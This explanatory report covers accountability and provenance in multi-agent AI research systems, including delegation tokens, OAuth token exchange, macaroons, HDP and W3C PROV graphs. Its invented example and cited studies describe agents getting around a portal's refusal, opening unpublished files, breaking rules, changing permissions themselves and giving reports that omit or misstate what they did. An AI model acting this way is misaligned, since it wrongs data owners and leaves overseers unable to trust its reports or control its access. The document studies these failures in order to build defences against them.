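# Accountability and provenance for information gathered by sub-agents in multi-agent AI systems

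## How a chain of AI agents gathers information

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that share the work of one task. Developers often arrange the agents in a hierarchy, in which an *orchestrator* divides the task, assigns the parts to *sub-agents* and combines what they return into an answer. People who use such a system for research may want to know who is responsible for what it did (accountability) and where a piece of information came from and how it reached them (provenance). Both matter when a sub-agent obtains information by breaking a rule, a contract or a law, and the orchestrator, which may have no sign that anything was wrong, uses that information in its answer.

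*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the language model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as a web search and feeds the results back. Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, an agent can use the loop to try another route when one fails. This helps when a search returns nothing, but it also lets the agent get past a refusal.

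### From a question to a finished answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a fairly full account of Research, a feature of the company's Claude models. The *principal*, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, submits a question. The orchestrator plans a strategy and saves it to a separate memory, because the system truncates the orchestrator's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then starts sub-agents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. Early versions gave less detailed instructions. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

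Each sub-agent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The orchestrator combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or stops. Finally, a separate agent goes through the draft and the documents and adds citations. In the 2025 version, the orchestrator waited for each batch to finish and could not steer a sub-agent while it was working.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way. It waits for all the results and then returns one consolidated response. In Anthropic's current developer toolkit, a sub-agent can also start its own sub-agents, so the *delegation chain*, the sequence of assignments from the principal down to the agent that acts, can have many links.

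Sub-agents do the searching so that the orchestrator does not have to read everything. Each one fills its own working memory with search results and passes on only the small part that matters, and the orchestrator never sees the rest. Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression." On the company's internal research test, a system of this kind outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, which gives developers a good reason to keep compressing results.

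### An invented example

Suppose a health-policy institute wants a short report on a country's medicine spending over five years. It runs a research system that uses another company's model, which makes the institute both the principal and the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. The institute tells the orchestrator to work from published sources, and the orchestrator starts three sub-agents.

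Sub-agent A returns a published spending table (a), which shows that spending rose by 32%. Sub-agent B returns a published price index (b), which shows that medicine prices rose by 20%. Sub-agent C asks the national statistics portal for the number of doses that pharmacies dispensed, but the portal refuses the request. C gets around the refusal, opens one of the statistics office's unpublished files, and returns a figure from it (c), which shows that doses rose by 14%. Infosecurity Magazine describes a real case similar to C's, in which an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal while researching medicine spending.

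The orchestrator then writes a report with three claims.

| Claim | Content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country's consumption of medicine grew | a and b together, or c alone |
| 2 | Prices rose faster than the number of doses | b and c, both necessary |
| 3 | Spending rose by 32% | a alone |

Claim 1 has two supports because consumption is commonly measured either by spending at constant prices, which grew by a tenth (1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10), or by the number of doses. Without c, the published figures still support claim 1, but claim 2 loses its support and claim 3 is unaffected. A reader at the institute cannot tell this from the finished text, where all three claims look like official statistics.

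### What drops out on the way up

C's transcript records the request, the refusal, the attempts that followed and the file. C's message to the orchestrator might be one accurate line, saying that doses rose by 14% according to the national statistics portal, with no mention of the refusal or the later attempts.

According to Anthropic's toolkit documentation, the orchestrator gets no more than that line because a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent. Only the final message goes to the orchestrator, which may summarise it again for the user. The software scans the message for text that imitates system instructions or mentions permission settings, but this is a defence against manipulation and does not check how the sub-agent came by its finding. The transcript goes into a separate file, subject to a clean-up period. The facts about origin therefore usually still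 exist when the answer goes out, but somebody has to look for them in the transcript before the clean-up.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of what the agents did, across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure was different in sessions that a human later had to correct.

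Much of that omission is harmless, since nobody wants a list of every file an agent opened. A more worrying result is that the further the agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled those plans instead of what they had done. C's report fits this pattern, since C planned to download a figure from the portal and its one-line message reads as if it had. The evidence comes from coding agents that report to developers, though, and it is an open question whether sub-agents that report to an orchestrator behave the same way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports were false, but gave up on that measure because the language model used as a judge had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader of the log found unsupported. An orchestrator that relies on a model to check its sub-agents' reports could well accept unsupported claims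 just as readily.

Other agents have misreported their work more directly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

The names of sources also get lost, and here the evidence comes from actual orchestrators and sub-agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems and picked out sentences in the systems' final reports that lacked adequate citations. For each sentence, they compared the last agent's output with its inputs. If the sentence was faithful and properly cited at that step, they repeated the comparison for the agent that had supplied the material, and continued until they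 reached the agent that introduced the error.

Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, and 7.1% in the weakest of the three systems. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors. About seven in ten of those were citation errors, in which the orchestrator relied on material that already lacked a source, dropped the source, or gave an incomplete set of sources. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited an internal note by one of its own agents, so a reader who followed the reference would not reach an outside source. The sample was small (20 queries), and the language model that classified the errors agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

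Part of this is easy to fix. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, the share of supported claims rose by about five percentage points. Replacing the sub-agents' notes with verbatim extracts raised it by the same amount. But a citation names a source and doesn't show how the agent reached it. C's line could pass their test because the portal's file does contain the figure.

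Files have the same limitation. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save large outputs to a file and pass the orchestrator only a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone" in which each retelling loses something. A file from C would preserve the figure exactly, but it would mention the refusal only if C included it.

### Improper means

Information is *improperly obtained* if the agent got it by exceeding its own scope, violating a third party's access controls or terms, or breaking the law. One act can do all three, but each is a different wrong against a different party.

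An agent's *scope* is the set of actions and resources that its delegation permits. If C had bought a commercial market report with the institute's money without approval, only the institute would have had a grievance, and C would not necessarily have broken any law. An agent that gets round a control, such as the portal's refusal, or ignores a website's terms against automated collection wrongs somebody outside the chain. An agent can also break the law while staying within its scope and respecting sites' controls and terms. For example, if its principal expressly tells it to compile personal details from open web pages, it may breach data-protection law even though no site turned it away. In the example of C, the agent plainly went beyond its instruction to use published sources and got round a control. Whether it also broke the law depends on the country's rules on unauthorised access.

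The distinction matters because different people can give permission. The institute could widen C's scope, but only the statistics office could open the portal, and neither can authorise an offence. This holds even under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent in the system, because the institute controls A, B, C and the orchestrator but does not own the portal.

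In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on rules like these, which the user has no authority to lift. They built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by violating a rule, for example by sending a payment that still lacks a second signature. The honest outcome is to stop before finishing and report back. They told 12 open models to keep going until the work was done and reminded them whenever they stopped early. On average, the models violated the rule in 43.6% of runs when it appeared in an internal document, and in 8.5% when the user stated it in the task.

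Ignorance explains very little of this, because in 98.3% of the document-rule violations the agent had the text of the rule in its context before it first used a work tool. Final reports often did not disclose the violation. Results varied widely around the average, from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another, and Lee and colleagues tested single agents in scenarios designed to leave no compliant way to finish. Still, C encounters a portal's refusal much as the models encountered those document rules, in the middle of the work and outside the instructions, and the models complied least with rules they encountered that way.

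### True information, and who answers for it

None of this affects whether c is correct. Doses may have risen by exactly 14%, and an official file may be better evidence than anything in print. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the agent's tool calls were justified. Quality checks will miss the problem for the same reason. Anthropic used a language model to grade research reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools, and c's figure could score well on all five.

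Somebody may have to answer for acquiring the information and, separately, for using it. C acquired the figure, c, and the orchestrator used it. If the orchestrator had discarded c, the intrusion would still have taken place and the statistics office would have the same complaint. If the orchestrator used c without any sign of the refusal, any fault in the use may lie with whoever designed a system that accepts findings with no account of how they were obtained. The assessment changes if C did mention the refusal and the orchestrator went ahead, and it changes again if the institute's staff read the transcript and published anyway. What each party could have known therefore matters a great deal in judging the use, but it does not undo the acquisition.

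An orchestrator can also use information in ways that are less visible than quoting it. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influence it. Suppose the orchestrator had received c first and sent A and B to look for published figures only because c suggested that consumption was growing. Claim 1 could then cite a and b, both lawfully obtained, even though the agents had searched for them because of the intrusion.

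### What a record must answer

Existing logs can list an agent's queries, the documents it retrieved and the code it ran, but *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticises them for failing to connect each claim to the evidence behind it. A *provenance record* has to answer four questions, which cover both what an agent did and what resulted from it.

- **Who permitted the act?** For C, the record should show the institute's instruction to use published sources, whatever part of it the orchestrator passed on, and the portal's refusal. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a separate policy layer should make and record the decision to allow an action, instead of leaving it to the model's own reasoning. "A blocked request should not quietly become an instruction to find another route."
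- **What did the agent do?** The answer is the sequence of requests, including the ones that failed. A record of successful downloads alone would make C's route look like A's.
- **What did it return?** This means the message or file as the orchestrator received it, since what the orchestrator could have known depends on that text and not on C's transcript.
- **What did anyone build on it?** Here the record has to link c to claims 1 and 2, leave claim 3 alone, and show that claim 1 has a second route through a and b. A flat list of sources at the end of the report cannot express that "or", which is one reason to store the links as a provenance graph.

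## How permission passes from a person to a sub-agent

The institute's instruction to use published sources reaches sub-agent C through the orchestrator. Each agent may also receive a credential, which is data it presents to show what it may do and for whom. An agent needs a credential to use a subscription database, though not to read a public web page. Suppose the institute subscribes to a commercial database of published statistics, and sub-agent B gets its price index there. A careful delegation chain might then look like this, with an authorization server (the service that issues access credentials) taking part in each step after the sign-in.

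| Hop | Who issues the credential | Whom it identifies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee signs in | The institute's identity system | The employee | Everything the employee may do |
| Employee to orchestrator | The institute's authorization server | The employee, with the orchestrator acting for them | Reading public websites and the database, for one day |
| Orchestrator to B | The same server, at the orchestrator's request | The employee, with B acting for them | Reading price tables in the database, for one hour |
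| Orchestrator to C | The same server, at the orchestrator's request | The employee, with C acting for them | Reading published pages on the statistics portal, for one hour |

It is quicker to skip all this and let the agent use a person's login or a shared administrator account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* illustrates the risk with developers' test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. If an agent does this with an administrator's account, the change looks legitimate, and the log records the account but not who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

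### Scopes within scopes

In the table, each agent may do less than whoever delegated to it. For C, the condition is

scope(C) ⊆ scope(orchestrator) ⊆ scope(institute)

where ⊆ means "lies within". An agent can pass on all or part of what it may do, and never more. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports a plain version of this rule from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If a person cannot get a record through the normal interface, an agent acting for that person should not be able to get it either.

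The statistics office never gave the institute access to its unpublished files, so those files are outside the largest of the three sets and therefore outside C's. The delegation to C satisfied the nesting condition, which only limits what one party may grant to another. C then acted outside its scope, and nested scopes alone do not prevent that.

Preventing it requires software that can check the limit. "Use published sources" is a sentence in a prompt, and the software that runs C may have only a setting that allows web requests. The Amazon and SANS specialists do not count prompts as controls, because an agent can ignore them and an attacker can override them. They recommend a separate policy engine that checks every tool call and refuses any that nobody has expressly allowed. For C, the engine could hold a list of permitted addresses on the portal.

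Broad scopes also increase the damage when somebody steals a credential. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, points out that the attackers did not have to breach Drift itself, since the tokens already gave more access than any single task required. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that moving to modern protocols does not automatically remove broad, role-based access.

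### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a family of standards that gives software limited access to an account without the user's password. The software presents a token, usually signed data that records who issued it, for whom, for which service and when it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how software can trade one token for another.

To get a token for C, the orchestrator would send the authorization server one token that represents the employee and another that represents C. The server checks both. The employee's token may include a "may_act" claim, which lists who is eligible to act for the employee. If the server approves, it returns a new token that identifies both the employee and C. If the orchestrator leaves out C's token, the result can only be impersonation, in which the receiving service cannot tell C from the employee.

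The new token can also carry the history of the delegation. Its "act" claim identifies the current actor, and a further "act" claim inside it identifies the previous one:

```
"sub": "employee",
"act": { "sub": "sub-agent C",
         "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" } }
```

The token's nested claims show an investigator that the employee's authority went to the orchestrator and then to C. But under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only." A database owner who distrusts the orchestrator therefore cannot refuse C's token merely because the orchestrator appears in the history.

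Narrowing is also optional. The server may issue a token with a smaller scope, and Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leave such policies to each deployment. A request can easily be wider than its sender intended, because it covers every requested scope at every requested service. If an agent needs to read from the database and write to the institute's shared folder, and asks for both in one request, it is also asking to write to the database and read the folder.

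### Narrowing a credential without the issuer

Token exchange needs an authorization server that the agents can reach. It may be more practical for an orchestrator that starts dozens of sub-agents to narrow a credential itself. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, online systems support this kind of delegation badly, although in the physical world people easily share part of a permission or pass on one that somebody else delegated to them.

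Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, allow both. The database's owner creates a macaroon by running an identifier and a secret key through a keyed hash function (HMAC), which produces a short tag that nobody can work backwards from. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

- tag 0 = HMAC(secret key, identifier)
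- tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "price tables only")
- tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "until 11:00")

The orchestrator gives B the identifier, the two caveats and tag 2. B can add a third caveat but cannot remove the first two, because that would require tag 0, which B cannot calculate from tag 2. The database holds the secret key, so it recomputes the whole sequence of tags, compares the result with B's tag and checks that B's request meets both caveats.

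Since caveats can only take permissions away, scope(B) ⊆ scope(orchestrator) holds automatically, even if nobody trusts the orchestrator to apply the rule. However, only someone with the secret key can check a macaroon, and its caveats list restrictions without showing which agents held the token. UCAN, a related format, instead uses signed delegations, which form a chain of identified parties. It requires every party to have a decentralised identifier, a digital identity that its holder controls through cryptographic keys.

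### A signed record of the chain

*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token meant to show which human authorised a task and how the task passed from agent to agent. The token does not grant access, so agents would carry it alongside their other credentials.

The institute would create the token at the start of the task. The token identifies the employee and the session, and includes an expiry time, by default 24 hours later. Its scope section contains the purpose in ordinary language ("a report on medicine spending from published sources"), a data classification, and yes-or-no settings for network access and data storage. The institute can add a list of tools and resources and a maximum number of hops. It then signs all of this with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes.

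When the orchestrator receives the task, it adds a numbered hop with its own identifier, the time and a short summary of what it intends to do. C adds the next hop. Each hop's signature covers the original signature, all earlier hops with their signatures, and the hop itself. If someone later alters the orchestrator's hop, the signatures on that hop and on C's both fail. Removing C's hop would be harder to notice, because no later signature covers it and the shorter chain is still valid.

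Whoever receives the token makes seven checks and rejects it if any of them fails:

1. the protocol version
2. the expiry time
3. the institute's original signature
4. gaps or duplicates in the numbering of the hops
5. the signature on every hop
6. the number of hops against the permitted maximum
7. the session identifier

Dalugoda estimates that ten hops take under two milliseconds and 4 to 8 kilobytes. The paper describes no test behind these figures, but the time is plausible, since eleven signature checks at under 100 microseconds each take less than 1.1 milliseconds. The checks don't need a network connection.

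In the protocol's current version, 0.1, the institute's key signs every hop, so a signature on C's entry shows only that somebody with access to that key recorded the hop, not necessarily C. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. The protocol records the scope but does not enforce it, and it cannot detect when the summary in a genuine entry misrepresents what the agent is doing. The scope section applies to the whole chain, and a hop has no field for a smaller scope. If the orchestrator restricts C to the portal's published pages, it can record that restriction only in the free-text summary.

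Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company that developed the protocol, and the paper reports no trial in a deployed system. There are few existing products to compare the protocol with. According to an index of 30 deployed agent systems that Dalugoda cites, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

### The confused deputy

Suppose C cannot find the number of doses on the portal and asks B for dispensing data from the commercial database. B provides it, even though only B has permission to use the database. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a component with privileges uses them for a party that lacks them. It can happen without anyone intending it, since C may just be trying to finish its task, as the assistant with the dashboard was. The request can also come from outside the system, when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an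 agent reads.

Nested scopes do not rule this out. B's and C's scopes both lie within the orchestrator's, but neither lies within the other, and C's request goes to a peer. A safe rule would allow the action only if it lies in scope(B) ∩ scope(C), the overlap of the two scopes. The database cannot apply that rule if B presents its usual token, which does not mention C. Even if B exchanges its token for one that lists C as an earlier actor, the database is not allowed to consider C when deciding on access. The authorization server would have to enforce the rule by refusing the exchange or narrowing the new token.

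Limiting B's authority also limits how it can be misused. Biometric Update recommends granting authority for one action on one resource, which the receiving system accepts only once and which expires if unused. In the table, B may read only price tables, so the database would reject a request for dispensing data no matter who prompted it. If B had the employee's full access, the request would succeed.

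### Stopping or extending permission during a task

If the institute notices at ten o'clock that something is wrong, it can revoke the orchestrator's token, but that may not stop C. A token exchange is a single event, and the standard by Jones and colleagues does not require that revoking the old token also revoke the new one. If C received an hour-long token at 9:55, it can keep using it until 10:55 unless the institute's system passes on the revocation. Shorter lifetimes limit how long C can continue, and the token in the standard's worked example lasts one minute.

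HDP has no revocation register, so that tokens can be checked without a network connection. It relies on tokens expiring instead, and Dalugoda suggests lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. A rival proposal, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to consult a central register before every action. This allows quick revocation, but agents then depend on the register being available.

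Revoking C's token might achieve nothing, because a public portal accepts requests without one. The Amazon and SANS specialists therefore combine revocation with blocking the agent's outgoing traffic. Neither measure takes back the figure if C has already sent it to the orchestrator. If C belonged to another company, the institute might need that company's help to stop it, because an organisation loses what Reid and colleagues call unilateral reach once other organisations' agents take part.

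If an agent needs more permission partway through, a person using HDP can issue a new token that refers to the old one, which leaves a record of how the scope grew. The difficulty is getting a considered decision from that person. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises NIST's August 2026 warning that people who receive constant approval requests may start to accept them by reflex. NIST mentions a "flight plan" as one alternative, in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops an agent that goes outside it. If the plan covered refusals, C would have had to stop at the portal's refusal.

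### Where the standards stand

Official guidance for agents is still at an early stage. NIST opened its project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for agents on 27 October.

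Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. Organisations should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* adds that NIST expects no single measure to stop a confused deputy and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. It is still inviting comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the term US agencies must now use for AI).

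The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has approved token exchange as a standard, but the proposals for agents are drafts by individuals. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the "act" claim has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient can see. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. HDP is another such draft. None of these drafts is binding, and a service that adopted one today could not expect its partners to understand the result.

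The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for sign-in standards, wrote in its March reply to NIST that users and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems, but many deployed systems cannot yet give them.

### What a valid chain proves

Suppose all this worked, and C carried an HDP token with separate keys for each agent. C's entry might accurately read "retrieve dose figures from the national statistics portal". All seven checks would pass both before and after the intrusion, because none compares C's actions with its scope. The portal's refusal would not appear in the token.

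The token would still be useful to the statistics office. It would show that the institute had asked for published sources and so had not given C permission to open an unpublished file. But the office would need separate evidence that C had opened one.

A broken chain doesn't show that there is anything wrong with the information, either. If A's token had expired a minute before it downloaded the spending table, the checks would fail, even though the table is public and A would have wronged nobody outside the institute. An unlawful instruction is still unlawful if the chain is valid.

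A policy engine that inspects each request can close part of the gap by stopping C from leaving its permitted addresses and recording what C tried. But the engine applies the institute's rules, and the refusal came from the statistics office. Unless the software around C passes that refusal to the engine, the engine may treat C's next request to a permitted address like any other.

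## Recording where information came from and how it was obtained

A delegation token cannot show that C opened an unpublished file, so the institute also needs a record of what C did and what the orchestrator produced from the result. Much of the work on such records starts from *PROV-DM* (2013), a general data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards.

### Entities, activities and agents

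The PROV model describes past events in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a figure or a claim in a report. An activity, such as C's access to the portal, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so the institute and its employee count as agents in PROV, as do the AI agents.

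Relations connect these things to each other. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what anyone planned.

| Relation | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | C's access used the unpublished file |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | C's access produced the figure c |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another by transformation, updating or construction | Claim 2 came from c |
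| wasInformedBy | An activity used something that another activity produced | The writing of the report drew on C's access |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | C carried out the access |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted as another agent's delegate | C acted for the orchestrator |

W3C illustrates PROV's wasInformedBy relation with the example of writing a celebrity article, an activity informed by intercepting voicemails. The same relation would apply if the article had drawn on an ordinary interview. A reader can tell that something was wrong only because the activity is labelled "intercepting voicemails", and PROV does not require labels to be that explicit.

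### What delegation leaves with the delegator

W3C defines delegation as giving an agent authority and responsibility for a specific activity, while the agent it acts for "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work." The institute therefore stays in the graph no matter how many agents there are between it and the portal.

Under the W3C provenance standard, an agent that delegates work retains some responsibility for it, but the standard expressly leaves open who bears responsibility and to what degree. In its example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way.

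The relation doesn't prove permission either. An agent can receive its authority "by itself or by another agent", and W3C intends the relation to cover representatives who act on their own initiative. In a 2012 email exchange with Luc Moreau, one of the standard's editors, contributor Simon Miles complained that he did not understand what the quoted phrase was meant to convey, but it stayed in the final text. As a result, "C acted on behalf of the orchestrator" is valid for the moment when C opened the file, even though nobody had allowed C to open it.

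When someone uses PROV to record that an agent carried out an activity, they can also name a plan, meaning the steps the agent intended to follow. The institute could store its instruction to use published sources as C's plan, and an investigator could compare it with what C did. W3C mentions this kind of check as a use for plans but sets no rules for what a plan contains, so a person or additional software has to make the comparison.

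### Which claims descend from C's file?

In W3C's notation, the record of C's access might look like this. The last item in the fourth line is the plan.

```
used(access, unpublished-file)
wasGeneratedBy(c, access)
wasDerivedFrom(c, unpublished-file)
wasAssociatedWith(access, sub-agent-C, instruction)
actedOnBehalfOf(sub-agent-C, orchestrator, access)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, institute)
```

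The graph also needs the derivations for everything else in the report.

| Result | Derived from | Route |
|---|---|---|
| a (spending rose by 32%) | Published spending table | |
| b (prices rose by 20%) | Price index in the commercial database | |
| c (doses rose by 14%) | Unpublished file | |
| Claim 1 (consumption grew) | a and b | 1 |
| Claim 1 (consumption grew) | c | 2 |
| Claim 2 (prices rose faster than doses) | b and c | 1 |
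| Claim 3 (spending rose by 32%) | a | 1 |

To find the claims derived from C's file, a program looks for everything derived directly from the file, then everything derived from those results, and so on until it finds nothing new. The first pass returns c and the second returns claims 1 and 2. No path leads from the file to claim 3, so the search does not return it.

Claim 1 was derived from the file but would still be supported without it. PROV's ordinary derivation links would not show this, because they record only that claim 1 came from a, b and c. However, the standard lets users add their own attributes to a link, so the institute can number the routes as in the table. Any program that reads the graph must then be written to interpret those numbers.

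The answer also depends on whether someone recorded the right derivations. The orchestrator used a, b and c while writing, and the same activity produced all three claims. A program that assumed every output came from every input would wrongly conclude that claim 3 derives from the file. W3C warns against this assumption with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, even though the painter used it. W3C does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

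### Capturing prompts and tool calls

Agents make too many tool calls for anyone to write these statements by hand. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) automated part of the work for scientific workflows at US national laboratories. They had noticed that agent software often stores prompts and responses separately from the data and computing steps around them, which makes it hard to see what an agent's decision affected.

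Their model treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool execution or language model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the language model (its name, provider and settings), and generates a response attributed to the agent. If a tool execution relied on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects the two. A user can therefore trace a result to the tool execution that produced it and read the prompt and response behind it.

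Souza and colleagues built this kind of recording into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer adds a one-line marker, called a decorator, above the code for a tool. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept records its inputs, its outputs and the agent that ran it. A wrapper around the language model records the prompts, responses and settings. Flowcept stores all of this in a database while the workflow is still running.

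This is convenient, but it records only what passes through the marked code. If C had written its own script to get around the portal's refusal, the marker on the script-running tool would capture the script and its final output, but it might miss the script's individual web requests, including any further refusals.

Souza and colleagues evaluated the system on a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer. Sensors collect data as the printer adds each layer, and a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for later layers. An agent running on GPT-4o picks a setting, which influences its choice for the next layer. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished.

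They demonstrated five queries on this workflow. One traced a decision back to the first input data, and another looked up the agent's decision at layer 2, along with its options and reasoning. The others retrieved the prompt behind a surprising decision, followed a decision's influence on later layers, and traced faulty data back to its origin and forward to the results it affected. The last query would be the most useful to the institute.

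The evaluation showed that people can ask these questions of the graph. It did not measure how often the answers are complete or correct, or how much the recording slows the workflow. It also did not test an orchestrator with sub-agents, although the model allows several agents. The query about influence on later layers follows links of use and generation, so for the institute's report it could return all three claims if the orchestrator wrote them in one step. Souza and colleagues describe no class that represents a permission, a refusal or a website's terms, and their implementation recorded only the agent's identifier and name.

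### Influence and support

The problem with claim 3 is that a log of inputs and outputs does not show what an output is based on. Wang and colleagues draw a useful distinction between support and influence. Information supports a claim if its content justifies the claim, and influences the claim if it changed what the agent did. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying any claim, and a document can support a claim that the agent would have made without reading it.

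They define nine relations in four families, according to the evidence needed to establish each one.

| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the contents | b and c together support claim 2 |
| Content derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other | c comes from the numbers in the file |
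| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually, run the task again without the suspected cause | c prompts the orchestrator to start A and B |
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | Usually, read the log | C's access used the file |

Use, Generate and Derive come more or less directly from PROV. Support and Contradict have no counterpart in PROV, which records how things came about and does not compare their contents. Invalidate marks a record as no longer reliable, for example because the statistics office has replaced the figure with a corrected one. Improper access alone would not justify applying Invalidate to c, since the figure may still be accurate. None of the nine relations expresses permission, although Wang and colleagues list permissions and errors among the contents of tool-use records.

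Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can share the same support links, so nobody can reconstruct a run from those links alone. For example, if c only prompted the search for a and b, claim 1 has the same support as it would in a run without c.

The records behind these relations also differ in reliability. Wang and colleagues call a record instrumented if the software around the agent produced it, inferred if a person or model judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it about itself. Use and Generate are always instrumented. Depend-on is always inferred, because a log can show that C sent a message but not that the report would have been different without it. The citations an agent writes and its account of its reasoning are declared. Wang and colleagues consider declared records the weakest, since an agent may cite a passage it did not use. This limits the query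 Souza and colleagues used to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, because it returns what the model wrote, which may not be what caused the decision.

More detailed logging does not solve this. For an agent that auditors will have to examine, Wang and colleagues advise developers to log each step and use the remaining resources for the ability to replay a run with something removed and for a consistent procedure by which people judge whether evidence supports a claim. Logging every word fragment would take more resources and provide neither.

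It is hard to know how well any system does all this. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete provenance chain. Some, for example, check whether a source supports a sentence, and others check whether untrusted data reached a sensitive tool. A benchmark built for one purpose rarely contains the correct answers needed for the other. The survey may have missed a suitable benchmark, because it started from 15 chosen works and followed citations to reach a total of 71. The finding is also limited because no second person independently checked the coding.

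### What an acquisition record needs

A graph with all nine relations could show that c came from the portal's file and that claim 2 depends on it. An investigator would need five more facts about the access to judge whether C obtained the figure properly. The table compares what these facts would be for B, which used its subscription normally, and for C.

| Field | B's price index | C's dose figure |
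|---|---|---|
| Method of access | Query to the commercial database | Request for an unpublished file, after an earlier request failed |
| Refusals met | None | One, from the statistics portal |
| Credential used | One-hour token for price tables | None presented |
| Terms in force | The institute's subscription contract | The portal's terms of use on that day |
| Permission relied on | The institute's instruction, and the database owner's grant of access | The institute's instruction, which covers published sources only; nothing from the statistics office |

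The permission field needs two entries because neither the institute nor the owner of the data can give permission on the other's behalf.

Refusals need some care. A portal may turn a request away because it is overloaded, and trying again a minute later is then perfectly reasonable. The record should therefore keep the portal's response and the time, not just a note that the request failed. PROV can represent this if the institute treats the refusal as an entity:

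```
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, first-request)
used(access, refusal)
```

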